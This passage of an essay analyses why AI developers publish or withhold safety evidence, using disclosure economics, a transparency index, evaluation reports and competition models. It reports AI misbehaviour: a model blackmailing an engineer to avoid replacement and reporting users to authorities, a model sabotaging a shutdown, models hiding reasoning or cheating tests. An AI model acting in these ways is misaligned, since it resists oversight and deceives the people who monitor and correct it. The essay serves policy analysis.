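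Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Receivers' actions fitted their stated beliefs, which suggests that they had misjudged what silence meant and were not simply careless.

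Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, publishing is free and every company has tested its model, but a quarter of customers naively infer nothing from silence and expect a silent company to score 50. The rest correctly expect *t*/2. If each customer pays an amount equal to the score they expect, a silent company receives 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × *t*/2 on average. Setting this equal to *t* gives a threshold of 20, the same as when publishing costs 10 and every customer is sceptical. If half of the customers are naive, the threshold is 33. The naive customers also lose money, because they pay 50 for models that score 10 on average in the first case and 17 in the second.

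Some buyers of AI systems are large companies with lawyers and security staff, who may be more sceptical than participants in a laboratory game, but they may also have less chance to learn. Receivers in the experiment learned to be sceptical when they were told the true answer after each round and could see that silence usually meant bad news. Buyers largely lack this repeated feedback about rare and serious harms. A company may use a silent developer's model for a year without a serious incident, but that would probably happen even if the model were ten times as dangerous as its competitors, and by then the developer may have replaced it.

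An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes from research of this kind that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI, a public body could publish a list of standard safety tests and show which developers have reported a result for each. Customers, who may not currently know that a test exists, would see a blank next to the name of any company that had not reported a result. This would be cheap and would not force anyone to disclose anything. But customers would still have to guess whether a blank meant a bad result, a high cost of publishing or no test at all.

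### Whether a duty to disclose reduces testing

Grossman concludes that there would be no need to require disclosure if proof were free and customers were sceptical. He adds that broad disclosure laws can do harm, because a company that fears being sued over an omission may publish an enormous amount of material, some of it irrelevant, and buyers must then work out which parts matter. But he urges "extreme caution" about applying his conclusion where disclosure is costly, and sees a possible use for such laws where buyers have no idea what to ask. Many buyers of AI systems are in that position. A hospital choosing a model, for example, may not know that developers test whether models sabotage research.

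The main economic objection to a duty to disclose is that companies may test less and so have less to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study companies that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests can publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers don't know whether a silent company has tested, so one that is hiding bad results can pass for one that hasn't tested, much as in Dye's case. If disclosure is mandatory, the company has to publish bad results too, which makes testing a worse investment. The duty also reduces the pressure to test, because customers know that a silent company has no results and don't suspect it of hiding any.

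Polinsky and Shavell use invented numbers to show that this can make a duty either better or worse for society. In their examples, 90% of customers would get a benefit of 5 from the product and 10% would get 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the other half. Welfare is the customers' benefit minus the harm and the costs of production and testing.

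| Chance that the harm is 4 | Rule | Companies that test | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory disclosure | Those with cheap tests | 0.79 |
| 80% | Voluntary disclosure | Those with cheap tests | 0.70 |
| 25% | Mandatory disclosure | None | 0.15 |
| 25% | Voluntary disclosure | Those with cheap tests | 0.163 |

When the chance of low harm is 80%, the same companies test under both rules, so the duty doesn't reduce testing. It does prevent harm, because under the voluntary rule companies that discover harm of 6 keep quiet and customers who get a benefit of only 5 buy the product anyway.

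When the chance of low harm is 25%, a test is worth 0.175 to a company under the duty and 0.218 without it. Since the cheap test costs 0.2, companies run it only if they are free to hide the result. A quarter of the companies that test find that the harm is 4 and publish the result. Most customers can then safely buy, when they would otherwise have stayed away. This benefit slightly outweighs the cost of the tests.

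In the second example, the duty does damage only because the cost of testing falls in the narrow gap between 0.175 and 0.218. Companies would run the cheap test under either rule if it cost 0.15, and under neither if it cost 0.25. Real costs vary more, so a duty would probably deter some tests, but the size of the effect would have to be measured because the theory can't predict it. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for deciding which rule is better.

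The objection also depends on who pays for the harm. It holds if companies are not liable, or if they are liable only for negligence and take enough care not to be negligent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so in the basic version of the analysis, mandatory disclosure makes no difference. If customers can also reduce the harm by taking precautions, and lose compensation when they don't, the company has a reason to publish bad news, because careful customers cost it less. As with warranties, strict liability has these effects only for harms that people can trace to the company and that it can afford to pay for.

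Two features of AI development weaken the objection further. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company decides how carefully to make its product before it learns the result of the test. An AI developer can use a bad result to retrain the model or restrict its use, so it has a reason to test even if it must publish what it finds. They also assume that the harm falls on customers, who buy less when they learn of it. Much of the harm from an AI system could fall on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and customers may care less about that. Publishing a bad result would then reduce the developer's sales less, though it might bring attention from regulators.

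Most importantly for evidence of safety, the objection is about bad results. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, companies publish good results without being told to, and the whole benefit of the voluntary rule comes from the additional good results they publish. Requiring companies to publish good results would therefore change nothing in that analysis, which assumes that publishing takes no money or work. If publishing does take some, the requirement makes testing less attractive by at most that amount. Publishing the clean run of 3,000 trials might take an afternoon, which would hardly deter a developer from running them.

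However, a law could not sensibly require developers to disclose only their good results, because that would make selective disclosure compulsory. A workable duty would have to cover the whole testing programme, including the failures, and the objection would then apply to the tests that might produce bad results.

### Requiring the tests

If a duty to publish results discourages testing, governments could require the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree in principle that if a government could perfectly control how much companies learn about their products, it should also make them disclose what they learn. But regulators don't know enough to control testing well. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and don't make them test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance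 to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, probably larger ones, because AI systems change faster than mattresses do. A developer could run every test on the list and avoid looking for anything else. The most important tests may also be ones that only the developer's researchers would think of, after noticing something odd in a model that nobody outside has used. Requiring standard tests would secure a minimum of evidence, but the problem Polinsky and Shavell describe would remain for everything those tests don't cover.

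A milder rule would make companies declare which tests they have run but let them withhold the results. This would remove the uncertainty in Dye's case, since customers would know which silent companies were withholding results. But it could discourage testing as much as a full duty to disclose would. If publishing is free and customers are sceptical, they will assume that any declared test without a published result went badly, and a company that foresees this may prefer not to run the test. The rule would do less damage if it applied only to tests that companies had to run anyway. Companies could not then avoid suspicion by skipping a test, and customers would know that any missing result had been deliberately withheld.

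## What developers publish and what they hold back

The evidence about what AI developers publish varies in strength. Anyone can check a *documented* fact against what a company has made public. A *press report* relies on a journalist's sources, who are often anonymous, and an *anecdote* relies on one person's account of working at a company. The documented facts show that companies publish test results more readily than the materials outsiders need to verify those results. There is less evidence that companies hold back findings that their systems are safe, and most of it is anecdotal.

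### The transparency index

The broadest survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 100 questions about what each of 13 companies discloses. These companies build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. This is the third edition and the latest on the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

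A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is withholding safety evidence. A company could lose a third of the points without withholding any safety findings, because thirty-four of the questions concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. Only ten come under the headings of risks and of safeguards built into the model. Disclosing how much water the final training run used can earn as much credit as disclosing risk tests.

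Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but with too little detail on methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, the extent to which a model's test material also appeared in its training data. A model can do well on such material from memory, so a high score may be weak evidence of how it will handle anything new.

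Companies have a fair reason to keep test questions private, since later models might be trained on them. That reason doesn't apply to train-test overlap, because a company could publish the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data without revealing the questions. But measuring the overlap takes work, and some companies may not know the figure.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but that drop may overstate the decline in openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out that 2025 was the first year in which the researchers changed the questions. They also raised the standard for several answers and added four companies, including the two that scored 14.

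Comparing the same companies across the two years removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new questions. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2, an average of 15.5. Mistral and Anthropic had also stopped submitting reports to the index, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. The clearest example of a company becoming less open is AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, though none of these is a safety finding. The index therefore shows a low level of openness in 2025, but it is weak evidence that companies had begun to withhold more about safety.

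Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest. This fits the idea that withholding information hurts a company more when its customers know what to ask, but the group has only four members, and one of them is IBM.

### The most consequential claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, the more important a claim is, the more pressure researchers face to let others check it. They see the reverse in AI safety and call it an "evidential inversion". They support this with a list of five types of claim.

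| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs to check it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, model version, judging procedure, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
| Effect of training | Training on human ratings cuts toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the original model, the program that scored answers in training, the test code | The scoring program and the test code |
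| Outside attack testing | Testers found no added help with weapons above a threshold | Test procedure, scope of the test set, the threshold and the reasons for it | Test procedure and reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methods, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Clear methods and independent access |

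The missing materials can change how a score should be interpreted. Suppose a developer gives a model 400 harmful prompts and counts 376 refusals, or 94%. In 40 of those, the model apologised, declined and then gave part of the answer. A stricter judge would count 336 refusals, or 84%. Two companies with identical models could therefore report scores ten points apart, and a customer who saw only the scores would pick the company with the more lenient judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research which found that published comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw.

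They also rank claims by how much depends on them. Ordinary image-recognition results are highly reproducible because researchers release the code, the model and a fixed set of test images. Scores on general-knowledge tests are moderately reproducible, and scores on safety tests are much less so. A developer's conclusions about risks to society influence governments, and outsiders can hardly reproduce them at all.

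The individual gaps are easy to document, but the ranking is a judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues based it partly on the transparency index and another scorecard, and did not try to reproduce a sample of claims. Even a company with no selfish motive would disclose less about the most consequential claims, because these are often about weapons or cyberattacks, where the test materials are most dangerous to publish.

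That explanation doesn't account for everything in the table's last column. Companies almost never publish their reasons for setting a threshold at one level rather than another, though those reasons would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Safety tests can also be made repeatable. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could reproduce it. When publishing the materials would be dangerous, they propose that authors show them to confidential reviewers or make a weaker claim.

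### Tests with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The first test estimates what an attacker who got around the safeguards could do with the model, and the second estimates how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead.

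A model that could help build a weapon but refuses 99% of requests to do so may be safe enough on the company's own servers, where the company can watch for abuse, but not as a free download, because users could strip the safeguards out. A model with no dangerous capability can do little harm even if it answers every dangerous request, but the company needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable successor.

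Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, looked at what six companies had published about models that came out mainly in 2024.

| Company and models | What the company reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results with and without safeguards, including figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a version that rarely refused had crossed set thresholds, but no results with safeguards |
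| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards only, and no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which did not make clear which version the company had tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | A brief test with safeguards |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety tests |

The labels could also be misleading. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so at least some safeguards must have remained. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" version refused. Google's omission mattered because its cloud service let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

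These facts about the companies' reports are documented, but the models are now several generations old, so the reports are a poor guide to what the same companies publish today.

Comparing results with and without safeguards also comes close to the experiment a developer needs before it can credit its training method with a clean run. A company that publishes only one set of results therefore leaves out evidence about whether its methods work, and other companies could use that evidence to choose their own.

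The results missing from the developers' reports could have been good or bad news. If Anthropic had tested Claude 3 with its safeguards on and they had held, the results would have been evidence of safety. Google's missing results for Gemini 1.5 without safeguards could have shown either that the model had dangerous abilities or that it had none worth worrying about. Bowen and colleagues write that Anthropic did not "evaluate or report" performance with safeguards, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had any such results to withhold.

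### Late reports and missing reports

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, outsiders could not tell during those weeks whether Google had tested the model at all. Goldman (2025) reports in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that an AI governance expert called the document Google eventually published "meager" and "worrisome".

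Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public releases. A safety report is most useful to people who are still deciding whether to use the model, so the delay mattered even if, as some people argue, a late report did not break the promise because the promise set no deadline. Either Google had its results on the day of release and kept them from those people, or it released the model before finishing its tests, which would be a more serious fault. Writing a full report takes time, but Google could have published a list of the tests and their outcomes much sooner.

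OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that the model did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. If OpenAI was right about the model's abilities, tests for dangerous capabilities would probably have given reassuring results. The company may therefore have left good news unpublished because it thought the news was unimportant. But customers might still have wanted to know how well the model resisted misuse, since a less capable model can also be worse at resisting it.

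### Embargoes and staff accounts

The *Financial Times* article about Google DeepMind's six-month embargo relies partly on former researchers. According to the summary in *On closed-door AI safety research*, researchers also had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models.

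If that is accurate, the rules would tend to delay safety work that describes a method competitors could use or presents evidence that Gemini is dangerous. They would be less likely to delay a clean test result, which would help Google sell Gemini and give competitors little useful information. The embargo also applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI in general, so the report doesn't establish how many safety papers were delayed, if any.

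The accounts from OpenAI staff are anecdotal, and they conflict less than they first appear to. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, but he had mainly seen work on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. Leo Gao said that most of OpenAI's research on existential risk is published, but that is a different and probably much smaller body of work. Gao also warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

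A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become harder over several years, and that it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution. This would hold back bad news more than good news. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. That team worked on controlling systems more capable than people, and OpenAI has since disbanded it.

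A prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A senior researcher there later gave a similar account and said teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

These are the recollections of a handful of people, found for the essay through personal contacts and online searches. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk about publication rules, while current employees have reasons to be tactful. It is fairly safe to conclude from these accounts that both companies keep some safety work internal, but they give no basis for estimating how much, or how much of it would help anyone outside.

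The companies have also published methods that their competitors can use. The essay's examples of openness include Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles, and a long paper from Google DeepMind on its approach to the safety of highly capable systems. Anyone who tries to explain withholding has to say why companies publish some such methods and perhaps keep back others.

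### Redactions in the Mythos Preview report

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview contains documented redactions, although the company published much else about the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic published a technical report alongside the risk report when it released the model in April 2026, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British security research centre, evaluated the model independently. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims.

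Anthropic's policy commits it to minimizing redactions and giving outside reviewers a private version, so some reviewers may have read the redacted passages. Other readers cannot tell what kind of evidence those passages contain. A redacted paragraph might describe a weakness in the company's security, a dangerous ability of the model, or a safeguard that works only while attackers don't understand it. Such a safeguard would be evidence that the model is safe, but publishing its details could help attackers defeat it.

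### Disclosures against a company's interest

Companies also publish findings that make them look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company where emails revealed that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead. In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

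Goldman describes headlines about a model that would "scheme" and "deceive", and complaints on social media that the results made people distrust both the model and the company. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product manager at Anthropic, had said before the launch that sharing its safety standards would pressure other companies to improve. Goldman feared that other companies would instead see the backlash and disclose less.

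Readers of *On closed-door AI safety research* disagreed about what had caused the backlash. One thought the press had punished Anthropic for its openness. Another thought the criticism was fair, because they had the impression that Anthropic was presenting the reporting of users as a desirable feature. A third pointed out that Anthropic had written in the system card that such behaviour could reach "concerning extremes". If the second reader's impression was common, Anthropic might have avoided some of the damage by explaining the finding more clearly.

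Nobody has shown how much the disclosure cost Anthropic in sales, but the loss cannot have been ruinous, since Wan and colleagues described Anthropic seven months later as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. The comparison with competitors was more unfair to Anthropic. Within days of the system card, the research firm Palisade Research said that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. A reader who had seen only Anthropic's report might have thought that its model was unusually dangerous, when that impression came partly from how thoroughly the report described it.

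A more recent example is OpenAI's awkward admission about its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. When it launched the model in September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) took this to mean that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

In simple economic models of disclosure, a company with a bad result keeps quiet if outsiders can't tell it apart from a company with no result. Anthropic and OpenAI published bad results anyway, so something besides immediate sales must influence them. It could be conscience, pressure from staff, earlier promises, or the expectation that outsiders would find the problem anyway. A company may also gain by admitting a fault, since people are then more likely to believe its good results. OpenAI reported Astra's improved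 resistance to jailbreaks along with the bad news about monitoring. These disclosures are good evidence that companies do not hide everything unfavourable, but weak evidence of their motives.

### Unreleased models

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic made a partial exception in its risk report of August 2026, which disclosed an unreleased model that outsiders might not otherwise have known existed. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report described this system, called Model 2, as noticeably better than earlier models at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

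*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI systems and people's control over them. Daily Sabah's summary of the article says employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. The sources worried mainly that models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* adds that the sources said the systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests.

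OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The second point matters for disclosure because it means people outside the company may have an interest in the safety of a model they cannot use. Model 2 wrote code and produced data inside Anthropic, so a flaw in it could have affected the company's other systems.

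The article adds limited evidence. The worry about hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI had already published about Astra, and two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee. But the sources are anonymous and make up a small fraction of the staff of two large companies. Alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than their colleagues do, so the number of sources is a poor guide to how common the alarm is. Outsiders also cannot learn from such accounts how often a model deceived its monitors, in which tests, or whether the companies later fixed the problem.

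Above all, the sources described evidence of danger. If they are right, Anthropic and OpenAI know of risks for which the public has seen no measurements. That would be serious, but it would not mean that either company was withholding proof that a model was safe or a method that would make other models safer.

### What a gap in the record can prove

A missing result may mean that the company never ran the test, that the model did badly, that the result was unclear, or that nobody has written it up. Only some missing results could be good ones, and that share is probably small, since companies like to publish good results.

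Suppose outsiders want to see the results of 100 tests. The company never ran 50 of them, did well on 25 and did badly on 25. It published 20 of the good results and 5 of the bad ones. That leaves 75 gaps, of which 50 are tests the company never ran, 20 are bad results and 5 are good ones. Someone who picked a gap at random and accused the company of withholding evidence of safety would be right one time in fifteen. If the company had published only 10 of its good results, the accusation would be right 15 times in 85, or about 18% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a company would have to withhold most of its good results, and run most of the tests, before a typical gap was likely to be one of them.

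Methods are harder to judge than results, because outsiders have no list of the methods a company might have invented. Companies also have weaker commercial reasons to publish methods, since they can profit from a method by using it. Staff accounts and embargo rules are therefore more relevant to methods than to results. However, methods can become known without being published. The former employee who described the Superalignment team's freedom to publish also said that breakthroughs at OpenAI tended to "diffuse around informally", which might carry them to other companies nearby, though probably not to companies in China.

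The essay suggests tracking how often companies publish safety papers compared with other papers. A fall in safety papers alone might be a sign of withholding, but it could also mean that a company had moved its safety researchers onto urgent product work. It would be more informative to compare when researchers finished each piece of work with when the company published it, looking separately at methods, good results and bad results. Companies have those dates, but they are mostly unavailable to outsiders.

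The strongest evidence of withholding would be a document showing that a company knew of a finding, understood who needed it and decided not to share it. Bert Dunn's memo shows that Babcock & Wilcox knew how operators should respond to a stuck valve. The accounts in *On closed-door AI safety research* contain nothing as specific about an AI system that a company had found to be safe.

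## Competition as a reason to withhold

A company that knows how to make its models safer than its competitors' has an obvious commercial reason to keep the method private. That reason may explain why the company withholds the method, but it justifies withholding only if disclosure would not reduce expected harm or would cost the company too much.

### The commercial motives

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists several motives for withholding safety research, mostly as possibilities rather than documented facts about particular companies. One is to be known as the only safe company, a reputation that matters most to corporate customers. This gives a company reason to withhold its methods but hardly any reason to withhold its results, since publishing good results helps it earn that reputation.

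Losing its reputation for safer models would hurt the company, but it would lose that lead largely because its rivals' models had become safer, which benefits the public. If the loss counted in full, the most useful methods would be the easiest to justify withholding. A better argument is that the company may have counted on extra sales to pay for the research, and might not have done it otherwise. That could justify a head start long enough to recover the cost, much as a patent does, but not indefinite secrecy.

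A company may also withhold evidence to gain an advantage under future regulation. If it can meet stricter rules quickly, it may win customers from companies that can't, and publishing its methods would help those companies catch up. Such rules are already arriving in the United States. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

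This motive is a weak justification. The company would be withholding the method while no law requires its rivals to use anything similar. Secrecy might also delay such a law, because legislators are unlikely to require a level of safety that nobody is known to have reached. The company could avoid this by telling regulators what it can achieve and offering to license the method, which would preserve some of its commercial advantage.

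Some safety methods also improve the product. A reliable fix for *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task, would make a model both safer and more useful. A company that finds one may withhold it to keep the better product for itself, or because it fears that stronger models everywhere would increase the danger. Only the second reason could justify withholding it, but that reason is easy to give insincerely, so it helps to look at how the company uses the method. If the company uses it to build and sell stronger models, it is adding to the danger it describes, though less than if all its rivals did the same.

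Finally, a company might be embarrassed to publish a method that it considers too expensive to use. Suppose a safeguard doubles the computing cost of every answer. A company with hundreds of millions of free users may find that unaffordable, while a bank that uses a model to approve large payments would hardly notice the difference. If the company withholds the method to avoid criticism, nobody benefits from it. Embarrassment is also minor compared with a serious accident, so this motive is the hardest to defend. The company could reduce the criticism by publishing the cost along with the method.

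### Crash data from self-driving cars

The best evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset comes from the self-driving car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. They interviewed twelve employees who worked with such data daily about how they managed and shared it, what difficulties they met, and what arrangements they would prefer.

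The researchers had expected that the usual practical problems, such as storage, privacy law and a lack of expertise, would not be the only obstacles to sharing data, and they identified two others. The first is that the data are expensive to prepare and reveal a good deal about the company that prepared them. Interviewees worried that a rival could learn how a company's software works from how it collected, stored and labelled its data. Even sharing within a company was politically difficult. The second is that interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their employer an edge. One guessed that "everybody is hoping they have the only dataset that has all the secret information".

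Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the interviewees handle the data but do not necessarily decide whether to release it. The study also does not measure how much a company would lose by sharing. But the interviewees' accounts fit the industry's conduct. Sandhaus and colleagues note that the law requires companies to share little and that they share little more than it requires. Official reports often give only general facts, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. The datasets that companies volunteer consist mostly of ordinary driving.

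The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. A self-driving car company must show that its car is safe before selling it widely, so safety knowledge determines which company reaches the market first. Developers of language models have mostly been free to release their products without such proof. They may therefore have less commercial reason to withhold safety methods now, but that reason may grow stronger as regulation tightens.

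Sandhaus and colleagues propose a shared virtual platform of crash-prone road situations, on which every company could test its software without revealing how that software works. This remedy would carry over well to AI developers, who could share the situations in which a model tried to sabotage its work while keeping secret the training method that stopped it. Rivals would then know about the problem and could test their own models for it, but they would not learn how to fix it.

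### The seat belt patent

Volvo's three-point seat belt is the standard example of a company sharing a safety technology with its competitors. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, the Volvo engineer who invented it, Nils Bohlin, gave up the patent so that other manufacturers could use the design freely, which has reportedly saved millions of lives.

The Volvo case supports a duty to share methods, but less directly than it seems to. A patent is a public document, so the seat belt's design was never secret. Volvo gave up the right to stop others from copying it or to charge them for doing so. A rival could also have taken the belt out of a Volvo and seen how it worked. Nobody can discover how a model was trained just by using the model, so an AI company that keeps its methods secret withholds more than Volvo could have.

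Volvo's choice also suggests a middle course for AI developers. A company could patent a safety method and license it for a modest fee, or publish it after a fixed period. Either would pay for some of the research. However, patents on training methods are hard to enforce, because an infringer could use the method inside its own data centre without anyone outside knowing.

### Free-riding

The argument for a head start depends on whether companies would do less safety research if they had to share it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a developer pays for safety work while others get much of the benefit, which suggests that companies would do less.

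Suppose a method costs $6 million to develop and would save each of six companies $10 million in accident losses. If the companies keep their discoveries secret, each develops the method itself and gains a net $4 million. All six become safer, but together they spend $36 million developing the same method six times.

Suppose instead that any company that develops the method must publish it immediately. Developing it is still worth $4 million, but a company that waits gains the full $10 million if another develops it. If the six companies decide independently and at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each develops the method with a probability of about 0.097. The chance that at least one of the other five develops it is then 40%, so waiting is also worth $4 million. The chance that nobody develops the method is about 54%.

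In this example, compulsory publication leaves people less safe, because under secrecy all six companies would certainly have had the method. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds a related argument for secrecy, which is that companies that must do their own safety work have less time and money for making their systems more powerful. Here the other five would spend $30 million that publication would have saved them.

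But the example exaggerates the problem. Real companies don't all decide at once, so if nobody does the work one year, a company can notice and do it the next. A company that would lose far more than $10 million from an accident may develop the method whatever the others do. And if the method costs $30 million, no company will develop it alone under either rule, even though it would save the six companies $60 million in total. Secrecy helps only when the work is cheap enough for each company to do by itself.

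The argument also applies mainly to methods that nobody has developed yet. Once a method exists, keeping it secret can only encourage later inventions, by showing companies that they may profit from what they invent. A subsidy or a prize could provide the same encouragement without leaving rivals' customers unprotected. Clean test results are less of a problem, because each company has to test its own model and cannot reuse a rival's result.

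### A pact to share all safety information

Companies could also agree to share what they find. If the six split the cost of the $30 million method, each would pay $5 million and save $10 million. But a member might take the others' discoveries and hide its own. A pact is *incentive-compatible* if each member does best by keeping to it as long as the others do.

Suppose each of the six members makes one safety finding a year. Each finding is worth $3 million to each of the other five, and sharing it costs the discoverer $8 million in lost advantage. A member that shares its finding receives $15 million from the others' findings and loses $8 million, a net gain of $7 million a year. A member that hides its finding keeps the full $15 million that year, but if the others always discover this and expel it, it gets nothing afterwards.

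Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar next year. Sharing forever is worth 7/(1 − *δ*) million dollars and cheating is worth 15 million, so sharing is better if *δ* is more than 8/15, or about 0.53. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents is well above this threshold and would keep to the pact.

If the others catch a cheat with a probability of *d* each year, members keep to the pact when *δ*(8 + 7*d*) is at least 8. With *δ* at 0.9, a 13% chance of detection is enough. An end to the competition is a bigger threat. If there is a 40% chance each year that one company pulls decisively ahead and no longer needs the others, *δ* falls to 0.54 and the chance of detection has to rise to about 97%. If that yearly chance is 45%, even certain detection would not keep members in the pact.

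A broad pact can lead a company to share findings that it would never share if it weighed each one alone. Suppose sharing a discovery would cost a member $20 million and bring it nothing directly, but expulsion would cost it future gains now worth $63 million, with *δ* at 0.9. The member therefore shares the discovery if the others would notice the omission. Under a looser arrangement, in which members choose what to contribute, it would withhold that discovery and contribute something less valuable.

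Members would disagree about whether a method that also improves the product counts as safety information. They would probably need an outside auditor with access to each company's research to detect hidden methods. The example also uses invented numbers and assumes six equal companies, but a company far ahead of the others in safety research may have little to gain.

### When the leader gains by sharing

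Suppose the others' findings are worth only $1 million each to the leading company. It would gain $5 million a year and lose $8 million, so it would refuse to join. It might still share if accidents at other companies hurt it. In the earlier example, publishing a method cut the total yearly risk across five rivals by 2 percentage points. If an accident at a rival costs the leader $400 million because customers are frightened and laws are written hastily, that reduction is worth $8 million a year, just enough to cover what the leader loses by sharing. If the rival's customers would switch to the leader after an accident, sharing would look much less attractive.

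The leader might also ask for something other than knowledge in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on competition between states, model a race in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard gives up another line of research. Their model works as follows:

1. Two states do research, and each advance brings benefits. Some advances turn out to have harmful side effects that hurt both.
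2. The first to reach a major milestone, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, gets a large reward. The other suffers a loss.
3. In each period, the leader can offer to share discoveries it has already made if the laggard stays out of the race.
4. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard starts racing again. If the laggard races, the leader stops sharing.

The laggard gains technology without paying to rediscover it or repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader faces less pressure to hurry. They don't need a court to enforce the bargain because each can punish the other by ending it.

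Sharing knowledge with a laggard can persuade it not to race when offering money would fail. If the leader pays over time, it loses its reason to keep paying once the laggard has no realistic chance of catching up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Paying everything at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race remains credible.

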